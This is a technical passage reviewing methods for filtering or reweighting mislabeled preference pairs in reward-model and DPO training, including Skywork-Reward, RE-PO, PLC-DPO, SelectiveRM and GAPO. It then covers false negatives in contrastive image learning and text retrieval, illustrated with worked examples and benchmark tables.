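The Skywork datasets show how developers combine such filters. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) started with about 378,000 public pairs and kept about 80,000. Most came from Magpie, a collection of synthetic pairs, each made up of the best and worst of five responses. The Magpie pairs were ranked by the average score of the two responses, not by the margin, and the top 30% in mathematics and programming and the top 10% in other subjects were kept. This favours pairs in which even the rejected response is good, and it preserves a range of margins.

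Liu and colleagues filtered the safety data differently, because adding all the adversarial pairs, which use prompts designed to trick a model, made the reward model worse at general preferences. They kept only the pairs where an earlier version of the reward model agreed with the label, which means a threshold of zero on the signed margin. Safety scores improved with almost no loss elsewhere. But this rule removes every pair where the earlier model disagreed with the label, so it discards correctly labeled pairs the model could have learned from along with the flipped ones.

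The table shows the average RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on an older mixture of about 700,000 pairs and on the Skywork data before and after selection.

| Model | Older mixture | 378,000 pairs | 80,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.1% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Most of the improvement came from using different sources, and selection added only about one point. About 5,000 prompts in the selected data overlapped with RewardBench, but removing them raised the averages slightly, to 93.1% and 94.3%. Liu and colleagues also tried losses that push the scores further apart, and none beat the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

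Further filtering with several language models and manual inspection left 66,000 pairs and raised accuracy to 94.9% and 96.3%. Adding back 20,000 carefully selected Magpie pairs that the original filter had discarded raised accuracy further, to 95.5% and 96.8%. The original filter had evidently removed some useful pairs, although Liu and colleagues were unsure whether the high scores came from better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

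*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies curation to a much larger collection, SynPref-40M, which has 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. In the first stage, people check labels and guide language models that judge more pairs. The second stage applies the agreement rule described earlier to pairs that no person has checked, so a label needs support from the "gold" reward model and at least one other judge. This rule checks which response is better but does not require a minimum margin. It can therefore keep correctly labelled pairs whose subtle differences the judges recognise, but also ties where the judges happen to share the annotator's preference.

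The result was eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At its release in July 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best existing 70-billion-parameter model on average. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports that the curated data outperformed every existing preference mixture. The new collection is far larger than the first version's 80,000 pairs, so the benchmark results reflect both its size and its curation.

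## Estimating pair by pair whether a label is right, reversed or a tie

A margin filter evaluates each pair once, before training. Several recent methods instead estimate each label's reliability during training and revise the estimate as the model changes. Most need neither a known flip rate nor an outside reward model, because they compare each label with the scores of the model being trained. If that model has learned a wrong preference, however, the comparison may make the labels that would correct it look unreliable.

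### RE-PO: a probability for each label

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu et al., 2025) adapts a 1979 statistical method for combining the reports of unreliable observers. It assumes that every pair has a true preference and that each annotator reports it correctly with an unknown probability η, the annotator's reliability. Training alternates between the two steps of expectation-maximization.

The first step estimates whether each label is right. A model with margin m gives the labelled order a probability of p = σ(m), and Bayes' rule combines this with the annotator's reliability:

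w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

The second step trains the model with w as a soft label, so the loss is −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p). It also sets each annotator's reliability η to the average w of their labels. To save computation, Cao and colleagues do both steps on every batch and move η only a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

In their main experiments, η starts at 0.9. While the model gives both orders equal probability, w is also 0.9, and training resembles label smoothing. If the model gives the labelled order a probability of 0.1, this exactly offsets the annotator's reliability, and w is 0.5. At a probability of 0.01, w falls to 0.08.

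In one example, a prompt asks for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses correctly answer 13, the number for a film. The rejected response adds a short explanation, while the chosen one then invents more texts and classifies them, sometimes wrongly. RE-PO estimates a probability of 0.037 that this label is right.

When η is above one half, a single update still favours the labelled winner even at such a low value, although Cao and colleagues write that the low value turns training towards the opposite order. This is because the derivative of the loss is σ(m) − w, and w is then larger than σ(m). If η was 0.9 in the example, the margin was about −5.5. A hard label would then give a derivative of −0.996, and RE-PO gives −0.033. RE-PO therefore removes about 97% of the label's influence without reversing its direction, and the model can learn the opposite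 order only from other pairs.

This derivative is the same as that of the likelihood correction for random flips, with ε = 1 − η. RE-PO's contribution is to learn ε, separately for each annotator if the dataset identifies them. Cao and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true reliability if the model already matches the true preferences. As they added noise to UltraFeedback labels in a test with a small Qwen model, the estimates closely followed the true reliability, measured by treating GPT-4o's judgements as correct.

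On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B from 28.5% with plain DPO to 35.5%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. It also improved results with three other preference losses on both models, and it beat label smoothing in six of the eight comparisons. Mistral's seven-point gain depends on the starting value of η, as the win rate was only about 31% when η started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. The datasets in these experiments don't identify annotators, so RE-PO learned a single reliability value for all labels.

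MultiPref does identify its 227 annotators. Training on it with RE-PO instead of DPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. RE-PO gave most annotators a reliability close to 1 and a minority a much lower one. A low reliability can come from unusual tastes as well as carelessness, because both often lead an annotator to contradict the model.

### PLC-DPO: a third state for ties

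RE-PO assumes that every pair has a winner. In PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues allow a label to be right, reversed or a tie. They judge each pair by its DPO margin, which training computes anyway, so the method takes no longer than DPO.

Because the typical size of the margins changes during training, PLC-DPO first standardises each one:

z = (m − μ) / s,

where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of recent margins. It then computes a score for each state:

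right: log π₁ + z/τ₁

reversed: log π₂ − z/τ₁

tie: log π₃ − |z|/τ₂.

The constants π₁, π₂ and π₃ are starting weights. In the default settings, τ₁ is 0.55 and τ₂ is 1.15. Smaller values make the weights respond more sharply to z. A softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all three, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights multiply three losses:

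right: −log σ(m)

reversed: −log σ(−m)

tie: softplus(|m|) = log(1 + e^|m|).

PLC-DPO treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, so the model can't lower its loss by shifting weight between the states.

Early margins carry little information, so the first 7% of training is a warm-up with plain DPO. After that, PLC-DPO mixes plain DPO with the corrected loss, whose share rises to at most 85%. The share is smaller for pairs whose state is uncertain, because PLC-DPO multiplies it by

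[(largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8,

which is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when one state has all the weight.

The table shows the result at full strength for four invented pairs, with μ = 0.2 and s = 0.4. The paper omits the starting weights, so the table uses assumed values of 0.8 for right, 0.1 for reversed and 0.1 for tie.

| Margin | z | Right | Reversed | Tie | Derivative, DPO | Derivative, PLC-DPO |
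|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.35 | −0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.07 |
| −0.6 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | −0.65 | +0.19 |

In the third row, the reversed state has a weight of 0.78, but the remaining share of plain DPO slightly outweighs the correction. In the last row, training moves the model away from the label, which never happens in RE-PO while η is above one half.

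Standardising the margins may lead PLC-DPO to reverse correct labels simply because their margins are below average. If the average margin grows to 1 while s stays at 0.4, a pair with a margin of 0.4 has a z of −1.5 and a reversed weight of 0.95, even though the model ranks the two responses as the label does. This did no visible harm on two fairly clean datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, where PLC-DPO did about as well as DPO.

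The tie loss is also stronger than it needs to be. A soft label of 0.5 gives a loss of softplus(|m|) − |m|/2, so the tie loss exceeds it by |m|/2. The tie loss equals the loss for a reversed label when the margin is positive and the loss for a right label when it is negative, so it always favours the response that currently scores lower. Its gradient hardly weakens as the gap closes. At a margin of 0.1, the derivative is 0.52, compared with 0.02 for the soft label, so an update can easily push the margin past zero.

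### Tests with flipped labels

Cho and colleagues randomly flipped labels in UltraFeedback, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method, and compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. The table shows the win rates at four flip rates. ROPO, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a noise-tolerant loss and repeatedly down-weights or removes uncertain pairs.

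| Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| Robust DPO ("rDPO") | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |

The last row may not show robust DPO. Cho and colleagues call the method rDPO, but in their list of baselines they cite a paper on length bias for it instead of the work of Chowdhury and colleagues.

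With only 80 prompts, the test has a margin of error of about 11 points. PLC-DPO's five-point lead over ROPO at a 30% flip rate could therefore be due to chance, but its lead over the other methods is too large for that.

In a larger test on Nectar and ORPO-mix, Cho and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models trained with PLC-DPO or ROPO against DPO models trained on the same labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 72.3% of comparisons on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix, while ROPO won 69.3% and 68.7%. The gap was much wider on the original Nectar labels, where PLC-DPO won 50.0% and ROPO only 25.9%, so PLC-DPO's main advantage over ROPO in this test is that it does less damage when the labels are good.

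Cao and colleagues found that RE-PO improved on DPO in every comparison, but Cho and colleagues report average win rates against DPO of 49.2% for RE-PO and 60.5% for PLC-DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The scale of the margins may explain part of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues used β = 0.01, so the log-probability ratios of two responses must differ by 100 to give a margin of 1. Even at a margin of −1, RE-PO with η = 0.9 puts the probability that the label is right at 0.77. With margins this small, RE-PO barely separates right labels from wrong ones, whereas PLC-DPO standardises the margins first.

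The main experiments used single training runs, with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model as the judge. When Cho and colleagues repeated some runs with three random seeds, PLC-DPO and ROPO scored close to each other on AlpacaEval 2 (59.4% and 58.1%) and on UltraFeedback (54.8% and 55.8%). PLC-DPO scored higher on the 80 Vicuna prompts (66.3% against 58.5%), but its standard deviation there was seven points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the two scored almost the same on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts (56.8% and 56.5%).

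### How much the tie state contributes

To test ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal ratings, labelled in a random direction. They again compared each method with DPO trained on the same data. PLC-DPO's average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 58.3% without added ties to 68.5% with 30%, and RE-PO's rose from 46.8% to 51.6%. Both probably rose mainly because the added ties made the DPO model worse.

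PLC-DPO handles ties well, but its tie state may contribute little to this. When Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on the original data to the 30% set, the average tie weight was 0.094 for the added ties and 0.084 for the other pairs. The reversed weight differed more, at 0.194 compared with 0.127. PLC-DPO thus weakened the labels on ties mostly by giving more weight to the reversed label, which a method without a tie state could also do.

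The difference on MultiPref is similarly small. The mean tie weight was 0.081 for pairs annotators agreed on, 0.090 for pairs they disagreed on and 0.100 for pairs that most often received a tie label. The order is as expected, and with more than 10,000 pairs it is unlikely to be chance, but a weight of 0.100 barely changes training. With the starting weights assumed in the earlier table, the scores can never raise the tie weight above about 0.11, even for a perfect tie.

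Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original labels. The table shows the resulting win rates, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Version | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without the tie state | 57.6% |
| Without standardised margins | 57.5% |
| Lower weights for uncertain pairs, no correction | 53.4% |
| Without the reversed state | 51.6% |
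| Without warm-up and confidence factor | 48.9% |

Removing the reversed state lowers performance by 7.4 points, while removing the tie state lowers it by only 1.4, which is within the variation between seeds. Cho and colleagues chose the four benchmarks on which the components made the clearest difference. Developers with many ties in their data would probably gain more from asking annotators to label ties than from inferring them from the margin.

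### SelectiveRM: leaving inconsistent labels unmatched

The methods described so far train a language model directly. Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM to train a separate reward model, using single responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs. It leaves out of the update labels that disagree with the model's predictions for similar responses.

It does this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two distributions. One distribution consists of the N labelled examples in a batch and the other of the model's N predictions, and each item carries a mass of 1/N. Matching the label of example i with the prediction for example j costs

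C_ij = ‖e_i − e_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j).

The first term is the squared distance between the embeddings of the two texts, which is small if their meanings are similar. The second is the loss between the label r_i and the prediction r̂_j. The sum for a match is therefore small only if the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every example, including those with wrong labels. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a share κ of the mass (the mass quota) and leaves out the examples that match worst. The model then trains on the matched labels and predictions, and the process repeats with the next batch.

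Suppose a batch contains five nearly identical responses, four labelled good (1) and one labelled bad (0), and the model predicts 0.8 for each. With squared error, the loss is 0.04 for each good label and 0.64 for the bad one, so a quota that keeps the 80% of labels with the lowest loss excludes the bad label. If the model wrongly predicts 0.2 for all five, the quota excludes only one good label, and the other three still raise the predictions. This protection is weaker in a larger batch, where the excluded labels may all come from one group of similar responses.

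Pan and colleagues found that the best quota is about one minus the noise rate. A developer therefore needs to know roughly what share of the labels is wrong, and a checker such as Cleanlab can greatly overestimate that share.

To test the method, Pan and colleagues converted ratings in three datasets into "good" or "bad" labels and flipped some of them in the training sets. They trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model and measured its mean squared error on unmodified test labels.

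| Dataset | Standard training | Every example matched | Partial matching without text distance | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM reduced the error by 24%, 11% and 36%. The best of 15 other methods for noisy labels came close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Partial matching without the text distance was nearly as good as the full method, so most of the benefit came from excluding labels that contradict the predictions.

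Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models with reinforcement learning. SelectiveRM raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench and from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT, another benchmark.

These results don't carry over directly to preference pairs, because splitting pairs into good and bad responses creates errors unlike the artificial flips. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes right labels are more consistent than wrong ones, so it may fail when the errors follow a pattern.

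### GAPO: lower weights for fragile margins

*Learning Where It Matters* proposes a more cautious method, GAPO, which never reverses or removes a label. For each batch, GAPO makes a small temporary change to the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin. In the real update, it then gives less weight to pairs whose margin fell sharply.

GAPO's weights separate good labels from bad ones only weakly. With 20% random flips, the flipped pairs received 16.9% less weight on average by the end of the first pass through the data. They made up 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs and 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth, so most pairs in the lowest fifth still had their original labels. It is unclear why flipped pairs would lose more margin. The temporary change works against what most pairs in the batch have in common, and a reversed pair should share less of that.

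On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral model trained with these flips had a length-controlled win rate of 27.8% with GAPO, 27.4% with Dr. DPO and 25.1% with SimPO, the loss GAPO builds on. GAPO takes about twice as long per step as SimPO. GAPO's weak weighting may help when the errors are systematic. In the test where flips favoured shorter responses, it remained the most accurate method at every flip rate of 20% or more.

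### Can a model confirm its own mistakes?

All four methods rely on the model being trained to judge its own data, but the effect of a wrong judgement depends on the method. Suppose a label is right but the model strongly prefers the other response. RE-PO still moves the model slightly in the right direction, GAPO usually moves it further in that direction, and SelectiveRM may ignore the label. PLC-DPO can push the model further in the wrong direction, which makes right labels on similar pairs look reversed too.

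Cho and colleagues built several safeguards against this self-confirmation into PLC-DPO, including the warm-up and the confidence factor. The first 20% of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. Removing the warm-up and the confidence factor together made the model worse than plain DPO, so early corrections seem dangerous without them.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the reversed weights find flipped labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the average reversed weight was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for unmodified ones. A flipped pair had a higher weight than an unmodified one 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left this figure almost unchanged, at 73.4%. A later start should have improved it if early mistakes had been reinforcing themselves.

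In another check, the reversed weights on 8,000 unmodified pairs predicted fairly well which labels would conflict with an outside reward model's scores. This reward model was not used in training, but the paper cites the same source for it as for the judge in the main tests, so the agreement and the high win rates may partly reflect the same preferences.

PLC-DPO did much worse when Cho and colleagues flipped labels only on hard pairs. The table shows the average reversed weights in that test.

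| Flip rate | Flipped pairs | Other pairs | Flipped pair has the higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 29.3% |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 36.8% |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 49.3% |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 59.2% |

At the two lowest flip rates, PLC-DPO rated the flipped labels as more reliable than the rest. Cho and colleagues point out that some of the other labels may be wrong too, but this can't explain why the flipped ones looked better than average. Perhaps the model already preferred the originally rejected response in many hard pairs, so flipping the label made it match the model's preference. Annotators may well make mistakes similar to the model's, for example when both prefer a confident answer with a subtle error.

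The checks also don't cover repeated training on the same data. Cho and colleagues trained for a single epoch, so each correction could affect later decisions only through similar pairs. Over several epochs, the model would score the same pair again after learning the reversed order, and the margin would then support the earlier correction whether or not it was right.

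## False negatives in contrastive learning for images and text retrieval

Contrastive learning trains a network to turn images or texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, so that similar items get similar embeddings. Search engines use embeddings to find passages that answer a query, and image classifiers can use them as input. Each training example has an anchor, a positive that should end up close to it, and a set of negatives that should end up farther away. When a network learns from unlabelled photographs, the positive is usually an altered copy of the anchor, such as a different crop, and the negatives are other photographs picked at random. Nobody checks what the negatives show, so if the anchor shows a dog, training also pushes its embedding away from those of any other dogs among the negatives. Unlike most of these negatives, a rejected response in preference data has at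 least lost a comparison.

The usual loss is InfoNCE. Let s be the similarity of two embeddings, measured as the cosine of the angle between them divided by a constant t, the temperature. If the positive has similarity s⁺ and the N negatives have similarities s₁ to s_N, the loss is

−log [e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N))].

The fraction is the probability that the model picks the positive out of the whole set. With a single negative, the loss is the pairwise loss of a reward model, with similarities in place of scores. The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity s_i is e^(s_i) divided by the denominator, so training pushes hardest against the negatives most similar to the anchor.

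The loss pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to e^s, where s is their similarity score, so false negatives, which tend to score high, do disproportionate harm. Suppose the photographs fall into ten equally common classes and each anchor has 256 random negatives. About 26 of those negatives will belong to the anchor's own class. If e^s averages 4 for those 26 and 1.22 for the rest, the false negatives are 10% of the negatives but account for 27% of the push.

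### The debiased loss

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, found a way to correct for false negatives without knowing which ones they are. A randomly drawn image comes from the anchor's class with probability τ⁺ and from another class with probability τ⁻ = 1 − τ⁺. The distribution of all images is therefore a mixture,

p = τ⁺p⁺ + τ⁻p⁻,

where p⁺ is the distribution of images in the anchor's class and p⁻ that of all other images. The ideal loss would draw its negatives from p⁻, which requires labels. But the loss needs only the average of e^s over p⁻, and the mixture gives that average indirectly. Averaging e^s over both sides and rearranging gives

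average over true negatives = (average over all images − τ⁺ × average over positives) / τ⁻.

The first average on the right can be estimated from the randomly drawn negatives and the second from altered copies of the anchor. If e^s averages 1.5 over the sampled negatives and 4 over the positives, and τ⁺ is 0.1, the estimate is (1.5 − 0.4)/0.9 = 1.22. The debiased loss replaces the sum over the negatives in the denominator with N times this estimate. With 256 negatives and a positive whose e^s is 4, the loss falls from 4.57 to 4.37.

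Sampling error can make the estimate negative, although e^s is always positive. If the sampled negatives average 0.5 and the positives average 6, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.6)/0.9 = −0.11. The denominator would then be negative and the loss would be undefined. Chuang and colleagues therefore replace any estimate below e^(−1/t) with e^(−1/t), the smallest value e^s can take, since a cosine is never below −1. At the temperature of 0.5 they used for small images, this floor is 0.135. Because the floor is a constant, the negatives have no influence on an anchor's update when it applies.

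The correction adjusts the average and can't identify individual false negatives. The debiased loss still pushes the anchor away from every sampled image, including other dogs, and compensates by pulling it harder toward the positives. If the positives were random images of the same class, the extra pull would cancel the unwanted push on average. In practice they are copies of the anchor, so the pull brings two crops of one dog together and does less to bring different dogs together. Copies also tend to be more similar to the anchor than other images of its class, which makes the subtraction too large. If the copies in the example averaged 6 while other images of the class averaged 4, the estimate would be 1.0 instead of 1.22.

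Chuang and colleagues' debiased loss improved on SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, by 4.26 percentage points on the image dataset STL10. With several altered copies of each anchor, it also beat a SimCLR model trained for 50% longer. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes and so fewer false negatives, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. On text, with neighbouring sentences from the same book as positives, it improved results on four of six tasks. The method requires a value for τ⁺, which is hard to set without labels because the developer usually doesn't know how many classes there are. Chuang and colleagues suggest estimating or tuning it. Their theory also assumes that all classes are equally common, which is often untrue.

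### Why hard negatives are riskier

Most random negatives are easy to tell from the anchor, so the network learns little from them. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, therefore gave more weight to hard negatives, those the network currently places close to the anchor. Their method uses an image as a negative with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the image's similarity to the anchor and β sets how strongly to favour hard negatives. At β = 0, all images are equally likely.

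But the images closest to the anchor are also the most likely to belong to its class. In the example with averages of 4 and 1.22, suppose every image has exactly its group's average value. False negatives then make up 10% of the sample at β = 0, 27% at β = 1, 54% at β = 2 and 80% at β = 3. Robinson and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the debiasing correction to the reweighted averages.

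To see whether the correction mattered, they trained four models on STL10, with random or hard negatives and with or without debiasing. Hard negatives with debiasing gave the highest accuracy. Hard negatives alone and debiasing alone did about equally well, and both beat plain SimCLR. Hard negatives therefore helped even though they bring in more false negatives, and correcting for those false negatives increased the benefit. With 510 negatives per anchor, the full method beat SimCLR by 7.3 points on STL10 and the best debiased model by 3.2. On CIFAR-100, another set of small images, the margins were 3.0 and 1.9 points.

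When Robinson and colleagues used altered copies of the anchor as positives, too large a β made the model worse. When they instead used labels to pick positives from the anchor's true class, accuracy rose with β and then levelled off. They used the labels only to choose positives, but positives from the true class also make the debiasing correction accurate. This is good evidence that false negatives, rather than hardness itself, limit how hard the sampled negatives can usefully be. In the sentence experiments, the correction caused numerical problems, so they had to use hard negatives without it.

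### Dropping false negatives or attracting them

Other methods from the same period try to identify individual false negatives and then eliminate or attract them. Elimination removes a detected false negative from the denominator of the contrastive loss, so training no longer pushes it away from the anchor. Attraction treats it as an additional positive and pulls it towards the anchor. The two best-known studies reached opposite conclusions about which is better.

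*Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith et al., 2020) detects false negatives by their similarity to the anchor image. A single crop of the anchor may show only a dog's head, which won't resemble another dog's fur, so the method compares each negative with eight further crops of the anchor and keeps the highest similarity. It treats the negatives with the highest scores as false negatives.

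They tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each anchor had 8,190 negatives, of which about eight would belong to the anchor's class. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings after 100 passes through the data.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.4% |
| Elimination, eight most similar negatives | 67.4% |
| Attraction, four most similar negatives | 68.2% |

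Removing just eight negatives out of 8,190 can matter, and in another test removing only two raised accuracy by as much as a point. This is because the loss pushes similar negatives away much more strongly. At a temperature of 0.1, a negative with a cosine similarity of 0.8 is pushed away about 400 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.2, so a few very similar negatives can dominate an update.

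By the end of training, about 40% of the detected images belonged to the anchor's class, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. Attraction worked even though most of the images it pulled towards the anchor had a different label. Many of these may have come from similar classes, since ImageNet separates breeds of dog, and pulling two breeds together does less harm than pulling a dog towards a lorry. Attraction depended much more on good detection than elimination did. It helped only for images with very high similarity scores, and it did worse than plain SimCLR when Huynh and colleagues compared negatives with the anchor alone instead of the eight crops.

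Perfect detection, based on the true labels, raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Huynh and colleagues report that their method closes half of this gap, with a gain of 4.0 points, but 2.1 of those points came from using the extra crops as additional positives and the other 1.9 from attracting the detected images.

In *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2021) detect false negatives by clustering. After each pass through the data, they sort all images into clusters of similar embeddings and treat images in the same cluster as false negatives for one another. At first they use only the most confident cluster assignments, because the network has learned little and its clusters are unreliable. They steadily raise the share they use from zero to 100% during training.

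The table shows their results on CIFAR-100. The middle columns give the share of false negatives that clustering detected and the share of true negatives that it did not flag.

| Use of clusters | False negatives detected | True negatives left alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 71.5% |
| All from the start, elimination | 31.7% | 99.09% | 71.3% |
| All after a tenth of training, elimination | 40.0% | 99.42% | 73.1% |
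| Gradually more, elimination | 43.3% | 99.65% | 74.0% |
| Gradually more, attraction | 28.6% | 98.91% | 70.2% |

Error rates on true negatives are low in every row, but true negatives are so common that the errors add up. Of 10,000 random negatives in CIFAR-100, about 100 are false. Gradual elimination would find 43 of them and wrongly remove 35 true negatives, so slightly more than half of the removed images would be false negatives. In the attraction run, clustering would find 29 false negatives and mistake 108 true negatives for false ones, so nearly four out of five images pulled towards the anchor would belong to another class. Attraction probably caused part of this error, because pulling the wrong images together makes the next clusters worse.

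The number of images each study attracted may help explain their different results. Huynh and colleagues attracted four highly similar images per anchor, while Chen and colleagues eventually attracted every image in the anchor's cluster. Wrongly eliminating an image removes one negative out of hundreds or thousands, whereas wrongly attracting one adds an incorrect positive to the few positives the network has. Attraction therefore seems worthwhile only for a small number of confident detections, although the studies also used different datasets and detectors.

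To see when false negatives matter most, Chen and colleagues also compared SimCLR with supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to treat all images of a class as positives. The gap between the two methods grew from 2.2 points when ImageNet was grouped into 9 broad classes to 6.4 points with all 1,000 classes, even though random negatives are less likely to be false when there are more classes. Chen and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm in datasets with many classes. But the supervised method also gains from additional positives, which may be more valuable when the classes are narrow, so the gap is not due to false negatives alone. Their own method reduced the 6.4-point gap to 3.1.

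Other researchers avoided the problem by not using negatives. BYOL (2020) trains a network to predict the embedding of one view of an image from another view. It reached 74.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the 74.4% Huynh and colleagues reached with their best settings.

### Score limits for mined passages

Text retrieval still depends on negatives, but its false negatives arise differently. A typical training example has a query, a passage marked as relevant and a set of unmarked passages. In MS MARCO, a large and widely used dataset, annotators looked at only a few passages for each query and marked the relevant ones. The collection may hold dozens of other passages that answer the query equally well.

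Random passages would rarely be false negatives, but they would be too easy to distinguish from relevant ones. Developers therefore mine hard negatives by searching the collection with an existing retrieval model and taking the highest-ranked passages other than the one marked relevant. A better retrieval model ranks more of the relevant passages highly, so it also finds more false negatives.

A common remedy is to limit how high a negative may score relative to the positive. *NV-Embed* (2024), which describes a general-purpose embedding model, takes its rule from NV-Retriever (Moreira et al., 2024). An existing model scores the query against each passage, and a passage can serve as a negative only if its score is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so candidates at 0.82 and 0.77 are dropped as likely false negatives, while one at 0.75 stays. *Nemotron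 ColEmbed V2* (2026), which covers models that search images of document pages, applies the same 95% limit.

Tying the limit to the positive's score makes sense because scores vary between queries. A score of 0.6 may be high for an obscure question and low for a simple one. But the rule relies on the marked passage being a good answer. If that passage is a poor answer and scores 0.50, the limit falls to 0.475 and removes many useful hard negatives. The rule also assumes that false negatives score near or above the positive, but a relevant passage with unusual wording may score well below it.

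*RzenEmbed* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model for text, images, videos and documents, uses a fixed limit instead, and compares each negative with the positive rather than with the query. If their similarity is above 0.95, it leaves the negative out of the denominator. This catches near-copies of the positive, whatever the query, but it can easily miss a passage that answers the same query in different words, because two good answers may have little in common.

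RzenEmbed combines this elimination with a version of the hard-negative weighting of Robinson and colleagues. It multiplies each negative's term in the loss by e^(9c), where c is the negative's cosine similarity to the query. The multiplier for a negative with a cosine of 0.8 is about 90 times as large as for one with a cosine of 0.3, so a false negative that the limit fails to remove can do considerable damage. The model beat earlier ones of similar size on a broad multimodal benchmark, but Jian and colleagues did not test the limit separately, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

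They did test a simpler precaution. Some of their image classification datasets have very few categories, and one has only two. If a batch comes entirely from that dataset and both categories are equally common, half of the negatives share the anchor's category. Jian and colleagues therefore merged all the classification datasets so that each batch contains many categories. The overall score rose from 65.7 to 66.3, but the gains came from videos and documents, and the image score fell slightly, from 71.4 to 71.0. If the improvement came from removing false negatives, we would expect to see it on images first.

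### Relabelling passages with a language model

A language model can judge whether a passage answers a query, which a similarity limit cannot do. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such judgments to clean seven retrieval datasets with about 680,000 training examples. To save money, they first used GPT-4o-mini to check every example for false negatives, then used the more expensive GPT-4o to recheck only the flagged examples.

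The share of examples with false negatives varied greatly between datasets. According to the paper's table, GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative in 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO examples, or 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. The share was about 33% in Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and 3% in a dataset of scientific papers. Many MS MARCO queries are vague enough for several passages to answer them. For example, a query about the meaning of yin and yang had one passage marked as relevant, and other passages that explained the term just as well were used as negatives.

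Thakur and colleagues then compared three ways to treat training examples that contain false negatives: removing the whole example, removing only the false negatives, or relabelling the false negatives as positives. They trained two retrieval models on the resulting data, E5 (110 million parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks. BEIR covers 16 datasets built by people, and AIR-Bench covers five specialist fields with test data generated by language models. Scores are in nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

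| Treatment | E5, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen, BEIR | Qwen, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.508 | 0.368 | 0.504 | 0.348 |
| Remove the whole example | 0.506 | 0.364 | – | – |
| Remove the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.374 | 0.502 | 0.348 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.365 |

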